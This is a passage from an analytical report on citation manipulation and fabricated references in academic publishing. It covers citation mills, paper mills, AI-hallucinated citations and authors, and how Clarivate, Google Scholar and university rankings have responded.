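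The ResearchGate data has a similar weakness. Because the site loads its pages piece by piece, the team captured only about a quarter of the references and citations, and Erdoğan and colleagues note that they may have missed suspicious references as a result. Missing data could also create false matches. If a paper has 40 references and the collection holds only ten of them, another paper that shares those ten will appear to have the same list. This is unlikely to explain the large groups that cite one author dozens of times, but some of the matching pairs may be false. Because the team started from accounts it already suspected, the results describe how these five accounts operate but cannot show how much of ResearchGate is like them.

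### Suspect papers in well-known cancer journals

An October 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* suggests that this also happens in peer-reviewed journals. The statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues examined 33,159 articles published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact journals in molecular cancer research. They were looking for the products of paper mills, businesses that write and sell fraudulent research papers.

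*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes a language model that compares a paper's title and abstract with those of retracted paper-mill articles. The model flagged 4,085 of the articles it screened, or 12.3%. According to Rediff's *How Research Paper Mills Manipulate Citation Counts In Cancer Journals* (2026), the flagged articles received 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years of publication, and most of their citations came from other flagged articles. Barnett attributes this to mills citing their earlier products in later ones, so that customers who buy a paper also get citations.

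The effect on journals may be substantial. In *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍*, a Chinese news report on an earlier version of the study, 许 (2026) reports that flagged papers supplied 57% of the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*'s citations. 许 also reports that paper-mill articles may have raised the journal's two-year citation rate, which is similar to the impact factor, by 10% to 21% a year. These figures must measure different things, because losing 57% of its citations would cut the journal's rate by more than half. The second figure is a better estimate of how far the journal's impact factor might be off. The publisher has said it is reviewing the findings.

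These findings depend on how accurately the tool flags fake papers. Adam Day, who founded a company that screens research papers, said earlier work had found that the tool mistook genuine papers for fakes. If it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers and caught every fake, about 1,500 of the 4,085 flagged papers would be genuine. Barnett accepts that some may be genuine, but argues that with so many papers the overall pattern would hold.

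That answer works if the mistakes are random, since genuine papers mixed in with the fakes would only make the difference look smaller. But the mistakes may not be random, because the tool looks for papers that resemble one another, and papers on similar subjects tend to cite each other even when nobody is cheating. The study's evidence about readers is harder to explain this way. The flagged articles collected more citations but had fewer readers, and people opened them less often online, whereas a popular subject should attract both citations and readers.

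### Who ordered them?

The studies above can show with reasonable confidence that citations are false. But a 2026 case involving SSRN, a site for research papers that have not been peer reviewed, shows how hard it can be to determine who wanted them.

Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how the data scientist Elle O'Brien looked up who had recently cited her and found a reworded copy of a paper she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The copy's six listed authors did not exist, though three had the same affiliations as the real authors. Its reference list included many works unrelated to its subject, and one researcher benefited most. A conference paper by that researcher had 91 citations at the time, all but four from sites that host papers without peer review. Fifteen of the citing papers were fakes on SSRN, which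 later removed them all.

The researcher appears to have paid for the citations, but he denies any involvement. He says that he noticed the abnormal citations himself and asked the sites to withdraw the papers, and he suspects an impersonator. A second researcher, whom the first fake paper cited often, has also denied involvement and asked SSRN to remove the paper. An innocent person would respond this way, but a guilty person might too after being caught.

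A person can end up with false citations in several other ways. A co-author or an employer could have paid for them, since both gain when a joint paper does well. Erdoğan and colleagues think that mills cite some authors only to make a reference list look natural, and they caution that appearing in one of their groups does not prove involvement. Some of the citations might also be mistakes in the index. Liebel opened every arXiv paper that supposedly cited the researcher's work and could not find the reference in any.

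A rival could also be responsible. Liebel and Baltes acknowledge that someone could use such a scheme to discredit a colleague, and Liebel told Retraction Watch that it could be automated. This is plausible because the seller from whom Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50 citations accepted an order from a person who did not exist, so it evidently did not check who was asking. Someone could buy citations to frame a competitor for the same price as citations to promote themselves. Nobody has documented such an attack, but the motive becomes stronger if indexing bodies or universities punish people for their citation patterns alone.

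Ibrahim and colleagues point out that self-citation and citation rings are visible in the network of who cites whom, because the pattern of links defines them, but a purchase happens outside that network. A payment record, an email or the login details of the account that uploaded the papers could show whether citations were bought, but outside researchers can't access any of these. Erdoğan and colleagues contacted several companies that advertise citations and still found it hard to establish who runs the accounts, which use invented names and seemingly AI-generated photographs.

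In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 32% of the articles citing the five suspicious authors were no longer on the sites that had hosted them, but Google Scholar still counted their citations. Moderators may have deleted the articles, or the people who uploaded them may have removed them to hide the evidence.

### False references that nobody ordered

In all of these cases somebody probably meant to raise a count, but contamination also happens by accident. The usual source today is the *hallucinated citation*, a reference to a nonexistent work that a language model produces because it looks like one that belongs there.

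The journal *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article that falsely cited six scholars, and its editor wrote to apologize to them. One of the six, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, told Retraction Watch in *Above and beyond* (2026) that she suspects most such citations are never discovered.

The largest attempt to count fabricated citations is an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026 as "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers." The team used an automated system to check references in papers added since January 2023 to PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the system counted a reference as fabricated if it could not find the title in any of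 four large databases, including Google Scholar.

One study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* puts the rate at about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and about 57 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

These are rates per 10,000 papers, not per 10,000 references. The team checked 97.1 million references, so only about one in 24,000 was fabricated over the whole period. The rate also differs from the share of papers affected, because one paper can contain several fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives that share in its title, and it equals 36 per 10,000 papers. Compared with the rate of fabricated references, this implies between one and two for each affected paper.

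The unit also matters when the audit compares types of paper. Topaz told 林 (2026), in the Chinese interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and other papers had 10.6, a difference of 57%. He pointed out that reviews also have longer reference lists. If reviews cite 57% more works on average, the share of references that are fabricated is the same in both groups, although someone who reads a whole review would still encounter more of them on average.

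#### How far to trust the count

Topaz told 林 that the system was 91% accurate after human reviewers had checked its results. This presumably means that about 91% of the references the system flagged were really fabricated, so about 360 of the 4,046 would be genuine. The figure can hardly apply to all 97.1 million references, because 9% of them would be almost nine million mistakes. The check covered 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

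The audit probably undercounted fabricated references. Practical Neurology reports that the team did not estimate what share of all fabricated references the system catches. The team also excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which a paper that does not exist is less likely to have.

These errors cast little doubt on the increase. Even if every reference flagged as fabricated from 2023 were a false alarm, the same error rate would explain only about 4 of the 57 per 10,000 in 2026.

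The cause is less certain. The team suspects language models because of the timing. Chatbots became popular in late 2022 and early 2023, and a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. With that delay, the increase would have begun in the second half of 2023, but it began in mid-2024. Researchers may plausibly have taken another year to start using chatbots for their references, but the publication delay is not evidence of that. According to The Decoder, the team does not rule out more activity by paper mills or changes in what the archive indexes.

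Some of the cases look like the work of paper mills. The same two authors appear on 11 papers in one surgical journal, which cover subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria and contain 15 fabricated references in total. But 91% of the affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked what an AI tool gave them.

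When the team checked, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers (all but about 45), though some of the papers were only weeks old. Topaz wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review.

It is not obvious what publishers should do about an honest mistake. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that research misconduct by definition involves intent. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that some hallucinated citations could still count as misconduct when they serve as the paper's data. A review that summarizes 30 studies depends on all 30 existing, but a study mentioned in passing in an introduction may not support any of the paper's claims.

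### Authors who do not exist

Language models also invent people. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to make up a scientist or other expert, and the same names kept recurring. One 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude gave the name "Elena Vasquez" about two-thirds of the time, and often paired it with "Marcus Chen." Google's Gemini tended to produce "Aris Thorne." Real people also have these names, so a name is evidence that a person was invented only if the affiliation and field are invented too.

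Through the names, the researchers found fake papers on ResearchGate, some of which claimed to come from two journals that do not exist. They then searched for those journals on Zenodo, an archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, and found 1,655 fake records. Zenodo gives each upload a DOI, a permanent identifier that other databases use to find and match papers. The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but Zenodo registered 99% of the DOIs in March and April 2026. The search did not use any author's name, yet Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

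Maiberg (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, brought the findings to a wider audience that August. "Contaminating" does not quite fit the definition used here, because the records were not created by accident. A model probably supplied the names by default, but somebody chose to upload hundreds of papers a month with false dates. The motive is unclear. The papers cite real work, which would suit a citation mill, but Brzozowski and Chung do not identify any customers.

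As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the Zenodo records, so the fakes had not added citations there to the papers they cite. They could still inflate citation counts in any index that imports them.

### Which false references change a count?

A reference adds to somebody's citation count only if an index includes the citing paper and matches the reference to a work in its records. Many false references fail one of these tests.

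| False reference | Does the cited work exist? | Likely effect on counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from a mill | Yes | Raises the customer's count |
| Added by a mill as camouflage | Yes | Raises the count of someone who may know nothing about it |
| Invented title without a working identifier | No | Usually none, though Google Scholar has counted some |
| Invented title with a real paper's identifier | Only the paper behind the identifier | May raise the count of an unrelated paper |
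| Mistake inside a citation database | Usually | Changes the counts in that database and any that copy it |
| Real but irrelevant paper suggested by an AI tool | Yes | Raises the count and looks normal |

Most hallucinated references should belong in the third row. They mislead readers checking a claim, but no real paper gains from them. Google Scholar is a partial exception, since it created entries for the nonexistent papers in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. A hallucinated paper that lists a real scientist as an author might likewise end up on that scientist's profile.

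A fabricated citation with a real DOI can add to an unrelated article's citation count. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote literature reviews about three mental disorders. It fabricated 35 of the 176 citations and supplied DOIs for 33 of these. Twelve of the DOIs did not work, and the other 21 led to real articles about something else. An index that matched references by DOI alone would credit those articles. The model also fabricated citations more often for less familiar subjects, at a rate of 28% for binge eating disorder compared with 6% for major depression. Citation counts are usually lower in small fields, so a stray citation makes a larger difference there.

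Databases can produce false citations that no author made. *uCite*, a dataset that combines nine public collections of citation links, reports that one collection lists a single paper as citing 1,645 others, and that 933 of those links are unreliable. The *Lancet* audit found a little over four times as many fabricated references in 2.5 million papers.

Accidental errors like these are scattered over many papers, so they rarely add much to any one author's citation count, whereas a mill concentrates its citations on the people who pay. One author in the study by Erdoğan and colleagues received 224 citations from the suspicious groups, equal to more than 5% of the fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit. When a committee compares two candidates, a few hundred false citations to one of them matter far more than a few thousand spread across biomedicine.

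For readers trying to learn what is true, an invented study may do more harm than a bought citation. A bought citation to a sound but irrelevant paper wastes a few minutes of their time, but an invented study can leave a medical claim with no evidence behind it. Paper-mill articles can do both kinds of harm, because they carry citations for customers and also report fabricated results. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) shows that some of these articles reach doctors and officials.

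Little is known about the last row of the table. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fully invented references are the "tip of the iceberg," and that the larger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. When the cited paper is real, checking that the reference exists will not catch the error, and the paper's author gains a citation. If an AI tool tends to suggest papers that are already well known, these errors will not cancel out, and the top-ranked papers will gain citations from people who never read them.

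## How indexing bodies have responded to citation manipulation

The journal in the earlier example has 300 citations to 150 recent items and an impact factor of 2.0. If a second journal inflates this count with 75 more citations, the impact factor rises to 375 ÷ 150 = 2.5. An indexing body that notices can subtract those 75 citations, publish no impact factor for the journal that year, or stop indexing the journal. When the citations mainly benefit individuals, it can leave those people off its lists of leading researchers, or cancel the list for a whole field. It can also take no action, which leaves the impact factor at 2.5.

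### Correcting the count

Removing false citations corrects the impact factor without punishing anyone, but someone must first decide which citations are false. For its main correction, Clarivate leaves that decision to publishers. Since 2025, it has left citations to and from retracted papers out of the impact factor's numerator, as Information Today's *Clarivate will stop counting citations to retracted articles in JIF* (2025) explains. If the 75 citations came from three papers, and the publisher retracted all three before Clarivate's calculation, the impact factor would return to 2.0.

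The rule has had little effect so far. It affected 1% of journals in its first year, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Retracted papers make up only 0.04% of the papers in Web of Science, Clarivate's citation database, although the retraction rate has recently risen to about 0.2%. Retraction Watch reports that Nandita Quaderi, the database's editor-in-chief, presented the rule as a precaution against wider distortion later. The rule also works only when publishers act, which they had rarely done in the cases that the *Lancet* audit found. A journal that inflated its own citation count has a small reason not to retract the papers responsible, because retracting them would now lower its impact factor.

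### Suppression

When Clarivate suppresses a journal, it withholds the journal's impact factor for a year but still indexes the journal and counts its citations. In the example, Clarivate would not publish the impact factor of 2.5, but the 75 citations would stay in the cited authors' totals.

Clarivate's *Web of Science Journal Citation Reports* (2020) describes how the company chooses journals to suppress. For self-citation, analysts check what share of a journal's citations come from its own papers and how much this raises its impact factor and rank, compared with other journals in the field. For citation stacking, where a donor journal raises a recipient's impact factor by citing it heavily, they check what share of the citations counted in that impact factor come from the donor, and whether the donor's citations concentrate on papers from the two years the impact factor covers. Clarivate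 suppresses both journals.

In the example, the donor supplies 75 of the 375 citations, or 20%, which would be fairly typical. In the two pairs listed in Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025), the donor supplied 17% and 31%. In both pairs, more than 80% of the donor's citations to the recipient fell in the two years that count. The 16 journals that Clarivate suppressed for self-citation that year had supplied between 49% and 92% of the citations in their own numerators.

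Few journals lose their impact factors, and the number varies from year to year. The table's counts for the first five years come from Retraction Watch (2024). Quaderi gave the 2026 figure in an interview with China Science Daily.

| Release | Journals suppressed | Journals covered | Suppressed per 10,000 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 | about 12,000 | 28 | Clarivate revised its self-citation test and began comparing journals within a field |
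| 2021 | 10 | – | – | |
| 2022 | 3 | – | about 1 | |
| 2023 | 4 | – | – | |
| 2024 | 17 | 21,848 | 8 | Coverage grew by 7,200 journals |
| 2025 | 20 | 22,249 | 9 | Clarivate stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers |
| 2026 | 8 | 22,643 | 4 | |

The 2020 peak came right after the change of method, and Clarivate later reversed two of those 33 decisions. Clarivate attributed part of the 2024 increase to the added journals. Many of them came from the Emerging Sources Citation Index, whose journals meet Clarivate's quality criteria but not its test of influence and previously received no impact factors. A guide from ZUEL Library, a Chinese university library, *【学科服务动态(2025年第四期)】2025年度《期刊引证报告》更新解读* (2025), shows that 11 of the 20 journals suppressed in 2025 belonged to that index, so the 2025 figure would have been about nine under the old coverage.

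### What a falling number could mean

The drop from 20 to 8 in 2026 looks like good news, but it is consistent with at least three explanations. Suppose that 100 journals manipulate their citations, a fifth of them go far enough to cross Clarivate's threshold, and Clarivate suppresses all of those. Any of the following changes would bring the number down to 8:

| | Journals that manipulate | Share that cross the threshold | Share of those that Clarivate suppresses | Number suppressed |
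|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | 100% | 20 |
| Deterrence | 40 | 20% | 100% | 8 |
| Evasion | 100 | 8% | 100% | 8 |
| Weaker enforcement | 100 | 20% | 40% | 8 |

Only deterrence reduces the number of journals that manipulate. (With counts this small, some of the movement is also chance.)

Some evidence suggests that suppressing journals changes their behavior. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2017), the publishing consultant Phil Davis followed 16 journals suppressed from Clarivate's reports in 2013 for self-citation. On average, self-citations had made up 70% of the citations behind their impact factors. The share was 37% in the first year after they returned, 26% in the second and 24% in the third, and only one journal went back to its old level. Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway, because the journals lost their impact factors after an unusually extreme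 year, and Davis had no comparison group. Still, a sustained decline that reached two-thirds by the third year is hard to attribute to chance. These figures don't show whether suppression also deterred other journals.

The same article describes a case that suggests journals can manipulate citations and avoid suppression. The editor of *Land Degradation & Development* pressured authors to cite the journal and his own papers. Within four years the journal's impact factor rose from 1.991 to 9.787, and its rank among soil science journals rose from tenth to first. The European Geosciences Union documented the abuse in its own journals, but Clarivate did not suppress *Land Degradation & Development* because it did not meet all the conditions for suppression. Davis worried that editors would conclude that coercion is acceptable in moderation. A journal manager replied that rivals with two or three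 times as many self-citations had overtaken the manager's journal, which was now looking for ethical ways to increase its own.

Researchers could distinguish deterrence from evasion by looking at self-citation rates in the journals that Clarivate did not suppress. If many of these rates were just below the level at which Clarivate acts, evasion would be the more likely explanation. Enforcement is harder to check from outside because Clarivate's lists omit the journals it examined but did not suppress.

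### Holds and delisting

Clarivate can also remove a journal from Web of Science altogether. It normally puts the journal on hold first and indexes none of its new papers while Clarivate's editors re-evaluate it against 24 quality criteria. Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* puts the average hold at about six weeks. A removed journal must usually wait two years to reapply. Since 2023 Clarivate has used AI tools to help decide which journals to re-evaluate first.

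Quaderi told China Science Daily in July 2026 that 85% of the journals put under re-evaluation are removed from the index. She attributes this to caution, because Clarivate starts a re-evaluation only after it has collected many warning signs. She may be right, but the 85% does not measure accuracy, since Clarivate decides both which journals to re-evaluate and which to remove. It also does not show how many bad journals are never re-evaluated.

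The 85% is also not a count of manipulators, because Clarivate acts against journals for other reasons too. In October 2024 it put the biology journal *eLife* on hold for publishing papers without accepting or rejecting them (Library Learning Space, 2024). Other removals had more to do with fraud. In March 2023 Clarivate dropped about 82 titles, according to Times Higher Education, and 19 of them belonged to the publisher Hindawi, whose rapidly growing special issues had raised suspicions about paper mills.

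#### *Heliyon* and *Cureus*

In September 2024, Clarivate put two very large journals on hold over the quality of their articles. One was *Heliyon*, a Cell Press (Elsevier) journal that covers all areas of science. During the hold, which lasted until 14 May 2026, *Heliyon* audited everything it had ever published and found problems including compromised peer review, irregular authorship and citation manipulation.

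Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* (2026) reports 1,197 changes to the journal's published record, including 687 retractions, 317 corrections and 80 expressions of concern. *Heliyon* published more than 17,000 articles in 2024 and around 3,000 in 2025. Authors have less reason to submit to a journal without an impact factor, but stricter screening probably also contributed to the drop, and the totals don't show how much each mattered.

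Elsevier regards the audit of its journal *Heliyon* as a success. In *Lessons from a large-scale audit* (Clear, 2026), the company says an 18-month review of more than 40,000 articles led to corrections affecting about 3% of them and confirmed the integrity of the vast majority. Sarah Jenkins, its director of research integrity, says the review took so long because each decision needed solid evidence and a fair process. This is a reasonable defense of the delay, but Elsevier was judging its own journal, and it needed Clarivate to lift the hold by 1 August for *Heliyon* to receive an impact factor in 2026.

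*Heliyon* is among the 15% of journals that pass re-evaluation, and it had to retract 687 papers. Clarivate's policy usually requires a journal to show retractions before a hold ends. That policy fits *Heliyon*'s case better than Quaderi's description of the 15% as journals that manage to prove their innocence.

Clarivate delisted the medical journal *Cureus* in October 2025, 13 months after placing it on hold. In its statement, Cureus (2025) defends the journal's "vital role" in sharing free, peer-reviewed research and case reports that doctors can use. It adds that its 2024 impact factor of 1.3 is still valid and that its articles from 2018 to 2024 remain in Web of Science. Delisting therefore stopped new papers from adding citations to the database but left the older papers in place. Clarivate removes a journal's past articles only in the most serious cases.

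#### *Scientific Reports*

The US National Library of Medicine runs MEDLINE, an index of biomedical journals, and PubMed, the search engine many doctors and researchers use to search it. In October 2026 the Library stopped adding new papers from *Scientific Reports*, the largest journal in PubMed by number of articles. Retraction Watch's *Scientific Reports on hold in PubMed while NLM reevaluates journal* (2026) quotes a 20 October email from the journal's chief editor, Rafal Marszalek, who wrote that the Library was reviewing the journal "following its significant growth in recent years" and had also paused archiving in PubMed Central.

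The present evidence is not enough to count *Scientific Reports* as a case of citation manipulation. Marszalek did not mention manipulation in the email, and the Library's policy is to re-evaluate a journal after significant changes, so fast growth may be enough to trigger a re-evaluation. The hold makes new papers harder to find, so they may get fewer readers and citations, but it has no direct effect on the journal's impact factor, because Clarivate calculates that from its own database.

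### Excluding researchers and closing a field

Clarivate also publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers, chosen from people who wrote papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. The list matters to universities, partly because a major ranking uses it. Clarivate calculates a longlist, then removes people whose records look suspicious.

| List | People excluded | Approximate share of candidates | Change in the rules |
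|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 300 | 4.5% | |
| 2022 | 500–550 | 7% | Clarivate began checking candidates against Retraction Watch's database of retractions |
| 2023 | more than 1,000 | 13% | Wider filters for extreme output, self-citation and group citation; mathematics dropped |
| 2024 | 2,045 | 23% | |
| 2025 | about 2,400 | 26% | Filters applied to everyone; mathematics restored |

The figures for 2021 and 2024 come from Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list*. For the other years, the share is the number of researchers excluded divided by the combined number excluded and listed.

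More manipulation and better detection would both raise the count, so the eightfold rise in four years does not show how many more people cheated. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025) explains that Clarivate changed what it looked for and, until 2025, applied some criteria by hand to particular regions or disciplines. The new filters changed who made the list, since about 60% of the previous year's researchers reappeared in 2025, compared with the usual 70%.

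Clarivate has also changed its standard of proof for excluding people from the Highly Cited Researcher designation. Retraction Watch's *Why misconduct could keep scientists from earning Highly Cited Researcher designations* (2022) describes that year's rule, which excluded people whom an institution, government agency, funder or publisher had found guilty of misconduct in formal proceedings. Clarivate may now also exclude someone for a suspicious pattern of publications or citations alone. This catches people whose universities never investigated them, but it could also catch someone who received false citations without asking for them.

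In 2025 Clarivate withheld 432 potential awards because of "hyper-prolific" authorship, meaning an extreme number of papers. Most of the researchers were in China, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025). Clarivate partly attributes such records to a custom of naming senior researchers as authors whether or not they contributed actively. This custom is a good reason not to credit them with all the papers, but it is a different offense from buying citations, and combining the two makes the total harder to interpret.

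That year Clarivate also removed highly cited papers by anyone it had excluded in 2024, so that a suspect paper could not help its co-authors onto the list. However, innocent co-authors also lose credit for these papers.

Clarivate took a more drastic step with mathematics, leaving the whole field out of its Highly Cited Researchers list in 2023 and 2024. The field produces relatively few papers and citations, so a small group that cites itself heavily can fill the top of the list. David Pendlebury, head of research analysis at Clarivate's Institute for Scientific Information, said that one topic had come to dominate and that it looked like gaming. The decision also excluded every mathematician who deserved a place.

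Clarivate brought the category back in 2025 with 65 names. The mathematician Domingo Docampo checked them with a separate algorithm that weights citations by the quality of the papers they come from, and his results agreed with Clarivate's. This is some evidence that the 65 belong there. Docampo tested only the people Clarivate had nominated, so his check can't show whether the filters wrongly excluded anyone.

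The most recent list of highly cited scientists appeared on 18 November 2026. In *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布！中国内地位居第二，中国科学院登顶机构榜单*, 王 and 宛 (2026) report that it names 6,802 people, who hold 7,090 awards because some qualify in several fields. They mention filters for extreme output, excessive self-citation and abnormal citation patterns, but don't say how many people were excluded.

### Google Scholar's response

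Google Scholar has done much less. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, followed up an advertisement on WhatsApp that offered 100 Google Scholar citations for $300. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent customer, whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Many came from two fake journals that reached Google Scholar through PhilPapers, an online catalogue of philosophy.

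PhilPapers removed every article from both journals within about a week of Richardson's analysis. Google has been slower to act on purchased citations. A year earlier, Richardson and a colleague had made a cat named Larry a highly cited author as a demonstration, and had also reported fake papers whose citations someone had evidently bought. Google removed the cat's citations within a week, but the purchased ones were still counted a year later. Google did not comment to the press, and it may have made changes that outsiders can't see.

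Many legitimate papers never appear in a journal that Clarivate would select, so Google could argue that Scholar, as a search engine, is meant to have wide coverage. But Google also adds up the citations and displays the total on each author's profile, which a search engine doesn't need to do. Richardson proposes that Google remove these totals if it won't police them.

### How well have the responses worked?

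Clarivate has measured how quickly it completes a re-evaluation, but not how long manipulation goes on before it acts. Its six-week average counts from the date it places a journal on hold. Suppression is slow because the impact factors released each June use the previous year's citations. A journal that started citation stacking in January 2024 would have kept its impact factor until June 2025, about 17 months later.

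Nobody knows how much citation manipulation occurs, so nobody has measured the share that indexing bodies catch, but Clarivate's rules leave some clear gaps. It does not suppress journals in the bottom quarter of their field by citations or impact factor, reasoning that they gain little from manipulation. It also tests journals, whereas a citation mill's customers are often individuals. Richardson found that the apparent customer had received irrelevant citations from Web of Science journals owned by Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature and Taylor & Francis. A thousand bought citations spread over 200 journals would add only five to each, too few for a journal-level test to detect.

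It is also unknown how many accusations are false, but at least one was. In 2020 Clarivate suppressed *Zootaxa*, a journal that had published about a quarter of all newly described animals in the previous five years, according to SciELO's *Bibliometrics*. Zoologists who name species cite earlier descriptions, many of which were in *Zootaxa*. A reader of Retraction Watch's *Indexer “obviously made a mistake” in sanctioning taxonomy journal, says editor* (2020) pointed out that the journal's self-citation rate had been 42%, 40% and 43% in successive years, so the change was in Clarivate's test. Clarivate reversed the decision later that year, according to MDWiki.

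Clarivate reversed two of the 33 suppressions, which suggests that at least 6% were mistaken. The share could be higher, since other journals may have had a good case and lost. The editor of *Climate Change Economics* told Retraction Watch that Clarivate had objected to citations from an environmental science journal, although climate economists ought to have readers in the natural sciences. Clarivate stresses that it does not accuse suppressed journals of wrongdoing. Its *Our suppression principles* (2020) explains that *Bone Research* was denied an impact factor in 2019 because other journals had distorted its citation count, even though Clarivate found nothing abnormal in its own content. A journal in that position loses its impact factor just as a guilty one does, which also harms researchers who need it for a promotion.

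Clarivate is more open about suppressions than about holds. Its 2025 list gives the share of self-citations or stacked citations behind each suppression, so readers can judge whether the decision looks reasonable. When Clarivate puts a journal on hold, it marks the journal's entry in its public catalogue, but Quaderi says it does not publish a list of journals under review, to protect the 15% that survive the review. On 19 March 2026 it put six surgery journals on hold, a week after Retraction Watch published an investigation into citations that one of them required from authors. Retraction Watch did not notice the holds at first, and Clarivate declined to share its specific concerns.

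An outside committee of 15 scientists and librarians advised the National Library of Medicine on MEDLINE until 2025, according to the blog post *MEDLINE from committee to consultants* (eagledawg, 2025). By then the Library was revising its selection process. Greater transparency is one of the revision's stated aims (National Library of Medicine, 2025), and the *Scientific Reports* decision is an early test of it.

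Whether manipulators move elsewhere is the least studied of these questions. Davis's 16 journals cited themselves less after suppression, but his figures don't show whether some began trading citations with other journals instead. *Heliyon* published about 14,000 fewer papers in 2025 than in 2024, and many researchers who would have published there, including dishonest ones, presumably submitted to other journals. Those who wanted a journal with a citation score could have stayed, because *Heliyon* remained in Scopus, which Elsevier also owns, with a score of 7.8, according to the journal's own statement.

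## Rankings built from other measures, and how errors spread

A measure built from other indicators, such as a university ranking, also contains their errors. If an indicator has a 20% weight in the ranking and someone inflates it by 30 points, the total score rises by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, even if the publisher calculates it correctly.

### Six points in the Shanghai ranking

ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)*, usually called the Shanghai ranking, scores universities on six indicators. One is the number of researchers on Clarivate's Highly Cited Researchers list, and the 2026 edition uses the 2025 list. This indicator carries 20% of the weight, which readers can check by recalculating the published totals. The table shows this calculation for the university in 30th place, then adds a hypothetical error of 30 points.

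| Indicator | Weight | Published score | Contribution to total | Contribution with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni with major prizes | 10% | 35.4 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Staff with major prizes | 20% | 23.0 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Highly cited researchers | 20% | 27.5 | 5.50 | 11.50 |
| Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 46.7 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| Articles in Web of Science | 20% | 63.6 | 12.72 | 12.72 |
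| Performance per member of staff | 10% | 23.1 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Sum | | | 38.01 | 44.01 |
| Published total (top university = 100) | | | 39.6 | 45.9 |

The error would move this university from 30th to 21st, but it would not change the rank of the university in second place, which is almost 20 points behind Harvard. The effect would be slightly larger than the table shows, because the last indicator divides the other five by the number of academic staff, so the false score counts twice.

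The score for highly cited researchers does not rise in proportion to their number. The top 30 universities' scores closely fit the formula

score = 100 × √(*n* ÷ 185)

where *n* is the number of places a university's researchers hold on Clarivate's list. (Someone listed in two fields counts twice.) By this formula, a university with nobody on the list would gain 7.4 points from its first place and about 30 from 17 places. The university in the table already has about 14, and would need roughly 47 more to gain 30 points. Universities with few highly cited researchers therefore gain the most from each one they add.

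### Paying researchers to change their affiliation

Universities can add highly cited researchers without hiring them full-time. In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering them part-time contracts, in one case for $72,000 a year, and asking them to add the university as a second affiliation on the list of highly cited researchers. ShanghaiRanking now counts only primary affiliations, but in 2023 the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that scientists in Spain had received up to €70,000 a year to name a Saudi university as their main workplace. At that price, 17 researchers would cost about €1.2 million a year and add about six points to a university's total.

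Part-time posts can involve real collaboration, and universities have defended them for that reason. It is misleading, though, for a researcher who works mainly in Spain to list a Saudi university as the primary affiliation. The citations may all be genuine, so Clarivate's filters for suspicious citations and output would not catch this. Publicity may have helped, since *El País* reported later in 2023 that dozens of researchers had dropped their Saudi affiliations from Clarivate's new list.

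ShanghaiRanking does screen some of its data. In its subject rankings, it gives universities credit for employing the chief editors of major journals, but excludes journals published by Hindawi, MDPI and Frontiers (ShanghaiRanking, 2025). This rule is easy to apply, but it also denies credit for editors of good journals at those publishers.

ShanghaiRanking (2026) emphasizes its "objective third-party data" when announcing its latest results. Outside data prevents universities from reporting better numbers about themselves, but it also makes ShanghaiRanking depend on Clarivate to notice when a researcher's affiliation is wrong.

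### Columbia's class sizes

A university can also raise its rank without gaining citations, because some rankings use figures that universities supply. U.S. News & World Report relies partly on such figures for its ranking of American universities, which had placed Columbia University second. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, published an analysis showing that several of Columbia's figures did not match other records. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus used the university's class directory to estimate that the share was between 63% and 67%, and Columbia later published a figure of 57%.

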